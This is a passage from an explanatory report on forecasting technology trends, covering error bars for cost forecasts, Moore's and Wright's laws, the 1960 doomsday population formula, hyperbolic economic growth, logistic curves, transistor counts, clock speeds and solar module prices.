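Longer histories gave better forecasts. As the number of yearly changes used to fit the trend rose from 4 to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they should if each technology's drift and volatility stay constant. If trends had changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to go beyond 16. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed some sign of bias, with costs falling slightly less than predicted.

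Of the 53 cost histories, 27 cover 15 years or less, but the longer ones produce far more forecasts. Going by the lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts. Milk, aluminium, magnesium, transistors and DRAM together account for almost half. The results stayed much the same when Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight, so milk is not responsible for the overall pattern.

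But no weighting can make up for missing data at long horizons. Twenty-six of the technologies have enough history to test a ten-year forecast, but only nine have enough to test a twenty-year one. Extending the paper's test to horizons of up to 73 years made no significant difference, but every forecast of more than 34 years in that check was about milk. Anyone who uses the formula for a forty-year forecast is extrapolating the error bars as well as the cost.

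The tests also covered little except costs. Farmer and Lafond's first attempts with production suggested that it strays from an exponential trend more often than cost does, so production forecasts need more caution. Lafond's 2025 review of the group's work also covers diffusion curves, which track how a technology spreads. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) develops error bars for technologies that spread along an S-curve. These can be very wide. The paper's 90% interval for the world's solar output in 2050 runs from about 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year.

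### Moore's law against Wright's law

A forecaster also has to decide whether to extend the trend over time, as in Moore's law, or over cumulative production, as in Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies. Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, they tested Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula based on annual production (which represents economies of scale), and two combinations. The combination of time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they removed it from the final comparison. An extra adjustable term lets a curve fit chance variation in the past data more closely, and the forecaster then projects that variation into the future.

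They compared the other five using 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law was the most accurate and Moore's law was close behind, though the gap widened a little at long horizons. The annual-production formula was significantly worse at short horizons. These differences were only about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies, so the choice of law matters much less than which technology is being forecast.

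Nagy and colleagues report that the square root of the logarithmic error grew at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. This means a typical cost forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison of Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies, this time modeling both as random walks. In their Wright's law model, each year's change in log cost is ω times that year's change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate overall, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

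In these tests, the researchers gave Wright's law the actual production figures for the years they were forecasting. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and any error in that prediction would add to the forecast's error. The two laws performed almost equally well even though Wright's law had this advantage, which is a further reason to prefer Moore's law for business-as-usual forecasts.

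Knowing future production helped so little because production had mostly grown steadily, which makes the two laws nearly equivalent, as Sahal pointed out. Lafond and colleagues show that with perfectly steady growth, the two error formulas are also the same. Wright's law would have more of an advantage if production sped up and slowed down, because the effect of experience would then be easier to measure. Lafond and colleagues also mention a 2008 test by Stephan Alberth in which Wright's law did far better, so the similar results here may depend partly on the data and the method. Alberth measured his forecast horizons in doublings of cumulative production instead of years.

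### Technologies missing from the tests

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose with a drift of +0.13, fast enough to double in a little over five years. The others included crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and onshore gas pipelines.

The study was meant to cover technologies that improve, but it selected them using their full histories, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. If a technology's cost fell for ten years and then climbed back over the next ten, a forecaster in the tenth year would have predicted further falls and been badly wrong. But the full twenty years show no significant improvement, so the study would exclude the technology and, with it, the bad forecasts. This survivorship bias makes trends look more dependable than they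 were.

As a robustness check, Farmer and Lafond randomly removed about half of the 53 technologies, 10,000 times, and found that errors still grew with the horizon in the same way, so the result does not depend on a few unusual products. The check cannot show the effect of dropping the other 13 technologies, because they were absent from every trial.

The work of Nagy and colleagues, who did not require costs to fall, offers some reassurance. Their data included refined cane sugar, which Farmer and Lafond later dropped, and it was among the easiest products to forecast. A cost that barely moves is easy to extrapolate. A steadily rising cost is also manageable, because the estimated drift turns positive after a few years. Trend reversals do damage forecasts, and it is unclear how many of the 13 dropped products had them.

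A larger selection effect comes from which technologies have published data in the first place. Nagy and colleagues used whatever published data they could find with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures. A technology that failed in the market would seldom leave such a record. Lafond and colleagues, who took most of their data from published studies of experience curves, warn of a strong sample bias. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Those data series end just before the 1973 oil shock raised the cost of the industry's raw materials.

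Some flaws in the data work in the other direction. The price of a television set, for example, doesn't reflect improvements in quality. Farmer and Lafond expect that consistent units would make the forecasts more accurate, so they regard their results as a lower bound on the accuracy that is possible. That may be true for products that survived, but consistent units would not add the missing products to the data.

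The error bars are best read as assuming that the technology keeps improving, so a forecaster has to add the chance that it doesn't separately. In Farmer and Lafond's original sample, 13 of 66 technologies, about one in five, showed no clear improvement. That is only a rough guide, because ten years of data can be too short to reveal a slow trend. If a forecaster puts the chance of no improvement at 20%, and a technology that doesn't improve would end up outside the interval, a 95% interval has a 76% chance of containing the outcome. Almost all of the added risk is that the technology will cost more than forecast.

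## How to choose between an exponential, an S-curve and a hyperbola

The error bars in the last section apply only if the trend is exponential. If the quantity follows an S-curve, an exponential forecast will eventually be far too high, and if it follows a hyperbola, the forecast will be far too low. A forecaster usually has to choose a curve before the three have diverged enough for the data to distinguish them.

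### Why early data fit all three

The formula for the logistic curve is

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and T is the year in which the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Long before T, the curve is almost identical to the exponential L × e^(k(t − T)). Dividing the first by the second gives

logistic / exponential = 1 − x

where x is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. At 10% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential.

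Suppose a quantity has a ceiling of 1,000 units and at first doubles every two years. When the exponential reaches 100, the logistic curve is at 91. Less than seven years later, the exponential reaches 1,000 and the logistic curve 500. After another seven years or so, the exponential is at 10,000 and the logistic curve at 909.

A gap of 10% is hard to see in real data. The transistor costs in the last section had a volatility of 0.24, so a typical year's shock was more than twice that size. Plotting the growth rate instead of the level helps in principle, because the rate stays flat for an exponential, falls for an S-curve and rises for a hyperbola. But when a logistic curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, say from 0.50 to 0.45. With a volatility of 0.24, the average of five yearly changes has a standard error of 0.24/√5, or 0.11, about twice that fall.

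A hyperbola is just as hard to recognise early on. In the simplest kind, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, so a quantity growing at 2% a year has 50 years left. After ten years it has grown by 25%, compared with 22% for an exponential that started at the same rate. After forty years it has grown fivefold, while the exponential has slightly more than doubled.

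### The doomsday forecast of 1960

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

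Because the exponent is close to 1, the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population, and each doubling takes about half the time left. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, by this formula, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The forecast named 13 November as a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. The forecast also held only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. But the three colleagues gave a reason for the hyperbola. In most species, they argued, crowding increases competition and slows growth, which produces a logistic curve. People can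 communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may improve living conditions and grow faster.

They also argued that adding 68 years to two thousand extended the evidence by only 4%. That is true when the extension is measured in years, but their formula has just under five doublings between the year 0 and 1958, and five more by late 2024.

The table gives the formula's value for the middle of each year. The exponential starts from the actual population in 1960, 3.02 billion, and grows at a constant 1.5% a year, the formula's growth rate for 1960. The last column is based on United Nations estimates. All figures are in billions.

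| Year | Doomsday formula | Exponential at 1.5% | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 |

In 1990, after thirty years, the hyperbola was still more accurate than the exponential. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was higher than the hyperbola predicted even at the halfway point to doomsday, which he put in 1994. By 2000 the hyperbola was 14% too high, about twice its typical error on the original data, and by 2010 it was 60% too high. The exponential did well partly by luck, because growth first rose above its 1.5% rate and later fell below it.

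The forecast's failure was visible earlier in the growth rate than in the number of people. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to an analysis by the economist David Roodman for Open Philanthropy. The formula's growth rate passes 2.1% in about 1980 and keeps rising, so from then on the forecast required faster growth than the world had ever seen. Anyone looking only at the number of people could easily have missed this. In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

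Cohen told Gibbs that the change came from people choosing to have fewer children. The 1960 paper had discussed families of about two children, but as something a society would have to bring about deliberately, for instance through laws or taxes. In terms of the four claims in the first section, the driver of the trend stopped operating while the metric was still following its curve.

The paper did include a kind of hindcast, reporting that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But this compares each earlier estimate with the date fitted in 1960, not with any actual event. It shows that the estimates were converging, which could happen whether or not the curve would hold.

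Other curves also fit the data. *End of the world in 2026?* reports a reasonably good fit with doomsday in about 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. A companion piece, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a ceiling to the equation and also reports a reasonable fit to world population.

### Hyperbolas and world output

Later researchers studied total economic output instead of population. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the growth rate of the world economy has risen roughly in line with its size, as it would on a hyperbola. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead described the same history as three successive exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each much faster than the one before.

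Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In its basic form,

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is greater than zero, growth speeds up as the economy expands, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55. His median date for infinity was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

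The mechanism behind hyperbolic growth is the accumulation of ideas. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation it adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input triples, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If this pattern continued, output would become infinite within a finite time, which Roodman reads as a sign that the model breaks down before then.

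He also tested the model on past data by fitting it to the data up to a given date, simulating many paths to the next date, and checking where actual output fell among them. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the next two values, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. The four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles. If the model were correct, the percentiles would be spread evenly, so the run of high ones suggests that the industrial revolution was a break in the trend. The recent low ones count against extending the curve to 2047.

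A little algebra shows how much the date depends on recent growth. Ignoring the random shocks,

years until infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.65% a year. At that rate, and with B at 0.55, the hyperbola reaches infinity 50 years later, in about 2069 instead of 2047. For population, where B is close to 1, the 1968 growth rate implies an infinite population in about 2016. By 2020 the rate had halved, which moves that date to about 2115.

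Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence for hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution. The best-known study, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), used population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE that seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel concluded that a one-off rise in growth around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbola.

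The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that much of the old data is unreliable, but replied that discarding it favours neither side. A series of separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano also argued that the series fits badly after 1500, when the data are best. Roodman, replying to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, added that any curve "fits" if the analyst may call every gap between the curve and the data an error, so the errors have to look random. If an S-curve levels off in 1950 and the population keeps growing, every later error has the same sign, which shows that the curve is wrong. He still accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past.

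Garfinkel's criticism most weakens the claim that twelve thousand years of history support a hyperbola. The case for the hyperbola then rests on its mechanism, part of which has stopped working because richer societies no longer turn their extra output into more children. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* considers whether AI could take the place of those additional people. It argues that 120 years of fairly steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration. This is a reason to keep the possibility open, but it doesn't support a particular date.

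### Logistic forecasts

An S-curve seems the more cautious choice, since nothing grows for ever. In the 1970s researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria used logistic curves to describe how one source of energy replaces another. Marchetti (1975), in *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, stated that the model was for forecasting and for checking the goals of energy research. If F is a source's share of the market, the model for two competing sources is

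ln(F / (1 − F)) = at + b

which is a straight line in time. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the forecaster knows the ceiling and needs to estimate only the slope a and the starting point b.

The logistic curve fitted past data well. The institute's researchers examined about 300 cases, according to *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model. Executive Summary* (Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 1978). The full report, *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979), called the curve an "invariant" and cited its great success in organising past data.

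The forecasts were less successful. Wagenvoort (2026) points out in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, that the model had oil's share of British primary energy falling almost to zero by 2000, but oil still supplies almost 30%. A likely reason is that energy is sold in several markets. Gas can replace oil in a boiler or a power station much more easily than in a car, so a decline that begins in heating need not continue through transport. The forecast got the path of oil's share wrong even though the ceiling was known.

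Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, has applied logistic curves to markets, energy and the spread of technologies. He thinks they suit anything that grows in competition. He has also used them to dispute the idea of a technological singularity, the runaway acceleration that Kurzweil expects, and has argued that the complexity of society may be at or near its peak. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but expects a new one to take over, so that the overall trend continues. Modis has a good case against any forecast of growth without limit. But knowing that growth must end does not tell a forecaster when it will, and a date taken from a fitted curve is unreliable.

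Wagenvoort measured how unreliable early estimates of an S-curve's ceiling are by simulating 10,000 logistic histories with a known ceiling and fitting a logistic curve to the early part of each. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was only about 0.4 times the true value, and the median fit put the midpoint seven years ahead when it was actually ten. The bias persisted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. Many combinations of ceiling and midpoint fit the early data almost equally well, but the slope of that data directly reflects the growth rate, so the estimates of the growth rate were about right.

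These results came from a fitting method that suited the simulated noise. With non-linear least squares, the traditional method, the median estimate was closer to the true ceiling, at 0.7 times its value, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times. Wagenvoort also devised a correction that simulates new histories with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures the bias in them and removes it. This brought the median close to the true ceiling, though the middle half still ran from about 0.6 to 1.25 times its value.

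Every simulated history had a ceiling, so the experiment shows how badly forecasters estimate an existing ceiling, but not whether a ceiling exists. A logistic curve fitted to a noisy exponential will often have a ceiling too, which a forecaster could mistake for a real one. The same caution applies to forecasts of solar deployment and to the S-curves that some analysts fit to AI time horizons, both covered in later sections.

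Even after growth visibly slows, the ceiling is uncertain because S-curves differ in shape. When yearly additions stop increasing, the ceiling of a logistic curve is twice the current level. For a Gompertz curve, a common alternative that levels off more gradually, it is 2.7 times the current level. Wagenvoort found that a shape between the two best fitted 120 historical cases, which implies a ceiling of about 2.15 times the current level. However, he kept only histories that covered a complete S-curve, so those cases are not evidence that a new technology will follow one.

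### What can justify a choice

A known ceiling is the simplest reason to choose an S-curve. If 5% of households own a device and the share doubles every two years, an exponential passes 100% in less than nine years, so it must fail before then. Physical limits work in the same way. Knowing the ceiling's minimum height is often enough. If the ceiling is at least 1,000 times the current level, a logistic curve stays within about 10% of the exponential for more than six doublings. A forecast of three doublings can then ignore the ceiling, though growth may still slow for other reasons.

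If no ceiling is in sight, the choice depends on the mechanism. A hyperbola needs a loop in which greater size causes faster growth, and the forecaster should check every link against recent data. In the 1960 loop for population growth, more people led to better technology, which improved living conditions, which led to more people, and the last link most needed checking. A forecaster who chooses an S-curve should name what will run out, such as customers, sites or cheaper ways to make the product, and estimate how much is left.

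Hindcasts from several past dates can then show which curve forecasts best. A single technology's history is a poor test because, until growth slows, the exponential will score best at every date, even a year before the slowdown. Histories of similar technologies that have already levelled off are more informative, provided the sample also includes technologies that failed early or are still growing. If the curves still score about equally, the forecaster can report both and give the year when their forecasts begin to differ by more than the error bars, since the choice of curve makes little difference before then.

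## Computing and the choice of what to measure

A forecaster can choose the right kind of curve but apply it to the wrong quantity. In June 2001, Intel (2001) forecast that in about 2007 its processors would contain a billion transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, and run at nearly 20 gigahertz (GHz), or 20 billion clock ticks a second. Both forecasts continued exponential trends. According to an Intel brochure, the company had demonstrated a processor with 1.7 billion transistors by the mid-2000s. But its i7 processors still ran at less than 4 GHz in early 2014.

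### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's original forecast, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the chip's cost over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely, so the cost per component falls and then rises. Moore put the lowest-cost number at about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he projected that it would keep doubling for ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

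The most complex chip of 1975 had about 32,000 components, according to Moore (1995), *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*. That is nine doublings from the 60 or so components on Moore's best laboratory chip in 1965, one fewer than he had forecast. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two, or about a year early. Moore had only six years of data. With the volatility of transistor costs as a rough guide, the error formula from the section on fitting trends gives a standard deviation of about a factor of 3.5, so his result was good but not astonishing.

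The score also depends on which chips are counted. Moore had forecast the cheapest design but scored himself on the most complex one, arguing that the two would never be far apart. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, notes that Moore's 1975 chart shows no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that no product of those years came close to what factories could make. Leaving them out is reasonable in a chart of the industry's limits, but it makes the progress of actual products look smoother than it was.

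*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in chip complexity since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely, which together explain a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called cleverness, mainly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. The newest memory chips, called charge-coupled devices, had almost no wasted space left, so he expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four. Without further gains from cleverness, he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years.

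Moore's arithmetic about the causes of growth gave him nearly the right new rate, but his inside knowledge of coming products led him to misjudge the timing. He expected the slowdown to take about five years because he knew that Intel had larger charge-coupled memories on the way. These proved so sensitive to stray radiation that Intel never sold them, and growth slowed at once. If the number of components per chip had kept doubling every year until 1980, chips would have had almost six times as many by then as they would at the slower rate. Moore later wrote in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that he "knew too much" when he made the forecast.

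The table starts with 32,000 components in 1975 and doubles the number every two years, so it tests Moore's revised rate without the five-year delay. The 1995 chip is a memory chip that Moore expected to go on sale that year. The figure for about 2015 comes from MacSurfer, and Nvidia announced the last chip in the table in 2024.

| Year | Trend | A leading chip | Chip as a share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
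| 1995 | 33 million | 64 million (memory) | 195% |
| 2005 | 1.0 billion | 1.7 billion (Intel processor, demonstrated) | 162% |
| 2015 | 34 billion | 4.3 billion (Intel server processor) | 13% |
| 2024 | 760 billion | 208 billion (Nvidia Blackwell, for AI) | 27% |

After 49 years, Nvidia's Blackwell chip was less than four years behind the trend, which is very accurate for a forecast. But the rows mix different products. Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon that work as one processor, and counting only one of them would add two years to the delay. The 2015 row covers one company's server processor, and some other makers' chips had more transistors. Mollick argues that Moore's law looks like one accurate statement because people have replaced it with a new version whenever the industry changed.

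Comparisons within one kind of chip avoid some of this trouble. Intel's Patrick Gelsinger calculated in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that the number of transistors on the company's new processor designs had doubled every 1.96 years since 1971. Mollick found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Progress then slowed, at least in Intel's server processors, which went from 410 million transistors in the mid-2000s to 4.3 billion about ten years later, doubling roughly every three years.

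### Why clock speed stopped rising

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, so for many years a faster clock was the simplest way to make programs run faster. In 1989 Intel forecast that its processor of 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at 0.25 gigahertz (GHz). The Pentium 4 of 2000 ran at 1.5 GHz, six times as fast. Intel made bolder forecasts after this underestimate.

| Forecast made | Target date | Transistors | Clock speed |
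|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2000 | 50 million | 0.25 GHz |
| December 2000 | 2005–2010 | 400 million | 10 GHz |
| February 2001 | 2010 | 1 billion | 20–30 GHz |
| June 2001 | About 2007 | 1 billion | Nearly 20 GHz |

The second row comes from Bekker (2000), *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, and the first and third from Gelsinger. In August 2001 the Intel executive Paul Otellini told developers that the Pentium 4's design would itself reach 10 GHz, according to the company's *Keynote Transcript* (Otellini, 2001). Three years later Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version (Singer, 2004, *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*). *Are Processors Running Out Of Steam?* (Sperling, 2014) compared Intel's 3.6 GHz chips of 2004 with its i7 chips ten years later, which ran at 3.5 GHz with bursts of 3.9 GHz.

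The cause was heat. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, which takes energy. Its power consumption is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ. The capacitance falls by κ and the square of the voltage by κ², while the transistor can switch κ times as fast. The power per transistor becomes

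(1/κ) × (1/κ²) × κ = 1/κ²

of what it was. Each transistor also takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so κ² times as many fit into the same space. The two effects cancel, and a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. With a κ of 1.4, a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and needs no better cooling. This is Dennard scaling.

Dennard scaling works only while the supply voltage keeps falling. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But some current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The rate of growth depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size. Figures in Horowitz, Alon and colleagues' *Scaling, Power, and the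 Future of CMOS* imply that lowering the threshold by 80 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about ten. Dennard and colleagues had noted in 1974 that this relationship between threshold and leakage would not scale. Leakage mattered little while thresholds were high, but by the early 2000s it had become a large part of a chip's power consumption, and the supply voltage almost stopped falling.

The insulating layer under the gate caused further leakage, which became significant when the layer was less than about seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Engineers replaced the insulating material in 2007, but they could not change the physics that set the threshold.

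If the voltage instead stays fixed as transistors shrink, capacitance falls by a factor of κ and clock speed rises by the same factor, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Twice as many transistors per square millimetre then produce twice as much heat. Even at the same clock speed, the heat rises by 40%. Chipmakers could accommodate little additional heat because power density had already increased 30-fold since the mid-1980s, as Horowitz and colleagues report. Designers had been raising clock speeds faster than smaller transistors alone allowed, partly by dividing the work into shorter steps. Gelsinger attributed the 50-fold rise in clock speed during the 1990s to a 13-fold gain from better manufacturing multiplied by a 4-fold gain from design.

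The trend in clock speed therefore depended on falling voltages and ever shorter steps, while the trend in transistor counts depended mainly on smaller transistors. Intel and its rivals went on shrinking transistors and used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Several cores finish a job sooner only if programmers can divide it into parts that run at the same time. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power had become the limiting constraint on the speed of a single processor. Someone who correctly forecast transistor counts and used them to predict the speed of a program that runs on one core would have got the speed wrong.

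### Disks and computing per dollar

Different measures of the same machine can also improve at different rates. Hard disk capacity grew quickly for decades, but speed lagged far behind because it depends on a spinning disk and a moving arm, according to the Computer History Museum's 2015 page on fifty years of Moore's law. If capacity doubles every two years and reading speed every six, then after twelve years a disk stores 64 times as much but reads only 4 times as fast, so reading all of it takes 16 times as long. Even a perfect forecast of capacity could therefore mislead someone planning how quickly to search an archive. Chip-based drives, which have no moving parts, replaced hard disks in many computers partly because they are faster.

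For most economic questions, the useful metric is how much computing a dollar buys. Moore explained in 2006 that chips had done so well by this measure because the price of finished silicon had stayed at around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. Each increase in density therefore made transistors cheaper, and by then the average one cost about a ten-millionth of a dollar. If the price per acre rises, the same increase in density saves less money, so forecasting density is not enough to forecast cost.

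The computing capacity of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?*. Progress per dollar seems to have been slower since. The 2009 machine that nearly matched Kurzweil's forecast cost about $1,000 and peaked at 0.9 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that people also use to run AI models, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 and peaks at about 105 trillion. That is 52 trillion per $1,000, or 58 times the 2009 figure, which implies a doubling about every 2.7 years. The comparison is rough because the later price covers only the card and neither price is adjusted for inflation.

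Nvidia also advertises 3,352 trillion operations a second for AI work on the same card. This figure counts operations on 4-bit numbers, which are much less precise than the usual 32-bit ones, and assumes that the chip can skip half the operations because they involve zeros. It is 32 times the ordinary figure, so a forecaster who adds it to a series of 32-bit speeds gains five doublings from a change of definition. Some of the gain is real, since many AI models work well with short numbers. But designers can't shorten 4-bit numbers by another factor of eight, so this source of progress runs out, like the cleverness Moore described. That limit matters for forecasts of human-level AI that start from computing per dollar.

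### How a forecast became a schedule

Moore told Mollick in an interview that he doubted anybody in 1975 was planning a business around his forecast. Later, companies did. A new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and designs from many firms at about the same time. A shared schedule reduces the risk that a supplier will be ready two years early and have no customers, or be two years late and delay everybody else. The Semiconductor Industry Association eventually published such a schedule, a technology roadmap that made a new generation every three years a formal goal.

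Moore wrote in 2006 that the schedule also made components shrink faster, because once companies knew their rivals were working to a three-year cycle, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead. Mollick largely credits foreign competition with keeping up the pace in the early 1980s. That competition intensified as firms standardised on the same memory chips and similar ways of making them.

The success of Moore's law is therefore weaker evidence for extrapolation than it looks, because the people who controlled the outcome were trying to make the forecast come true. Coordination may also help explain why Farmer and Lafond found transistor costs unusually steady for their rate of progress. Forecasters should not expect the same steadiness in an industry without a roadmap.

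Publishing a roadmap won't necessarily produce the same progress elsewhere. Intel also set targets for clock speed and missed them, despite having the same money, engineers and fear of competitors behind them. For density, Moore could always see how to make the next two or three generations, and buyers wanted nearly all the memory that factories could produce. An industry without known next steps, or customers for each one, could not keep to its schedule. Even a target that is met can hold progress back if companies treat it as fast enough.

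### Choosing a metric and spotting a break

The safest metric is the one closest to the result that matters, even if a better-known one has a longer and smoother history. To predict when a weather model will run ten times faster, a forecaster should extrapolate the measured speed of weather models. If that record is too short, the forecaster can use transistor counts instead, but must then justify the link between transistor counts and model speed and widen the error bars in case that link changes.

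Next, the forecaster can split the trend into its causes, as Moore did in 1975, and estimate how much more each can contribute. Trends that merely accompany it can be left out. Moore also said in 1975 that wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, had been growing about as fast as the chips and could be expected to continue. A colleague later told him that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. The industry was using 12-inch wafers in the mid-2000s, yet the number of transistors on a chip had kept growing.

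Forecasters can also combine forecasts of different metrics to check whether the result is possible. Moore recalled that at a conference in 1964, one executive forecast that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year in about a decade. Another expected 250,000 gates on a wafer, and a third expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the entire industry would make only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total manufacturing cost of $30,000. The forecast of 750 million gates, which had impressed Moore most, turned out to be far too low.

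The same check exposed the problem with clock speed before the trend broke. In a 2001 paper, Gelsinger combined the trends in transistors, chip size, voltage and clock speed, and found that processors would soon need a prohibitive amount of power. He warned that the industry could not continue as it had, yet still forecast 20 to 30 GHz. He had some reason for optimism, because manufacturers had escaped a power crisis in the 1980s by switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that cut a processor's power use roughly tenfold, but this time they had no comparable replacement ready.

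A trend may be close to breaking when something else has to grow exponentially to sustain it. Clock speed needed exponentially more power, and transistor density has needed exponentially more money. Moore reported in 1995 that a typical production machine had cost $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. A change in what companies promote can also be a sign. Otellini spoke of a "power wall" and told developers to think beyond clock speed in the same speech in which he promised 10 GHz, three years before Intel cancelled its 4 GHz chip.

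Such signs also produce false alarms. Many in the industry expected the standard method of printing circuits with light to become useless by the mid-1980s, but engineers kept improving it. In 1995 Moore had trouble believing that it would work comfortably for lines 0.18 micrometres wide, but by 2006 Intel was making chips with features half that size. Engineers could overcome these limits by replacing particular machines and materials, whereas the limit on voltage deserved more weight because it came from the behaviour of electrons at room temperature. A forecaster who can't tell which kind of limit lies ahead can trust the trend for as long as the known next steps last and use wider error bars after that.

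## Energy and the search for what drives a trend

Solar panels and nuclear reactors both became usable products in the late 1950s. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and in 1958 the satellite Vanguard I carried solar cells into orbit. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two to three times more expensive. Governments funded both technologies, and both spread quickly at first. Anyone judging forecasts about them at the time would have needed evidence that their costs were heading in opposite directions.

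### Solar module prices

Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of prices for solar modules, the finished panels. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year, with a volatility of 0.15. At that rate, the central forecast for 2030 is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 a watt

Under the error formula from the section on fitting trends, which allows for shocks that carry over, one standard deviation is a factor of about 2.8. Modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 only if the forecast missed by 1.6 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 5%. The probability is this high, despite the long record of decline, because the volatility estimate includes the early 2000s, when module prices strayed far from their trend.

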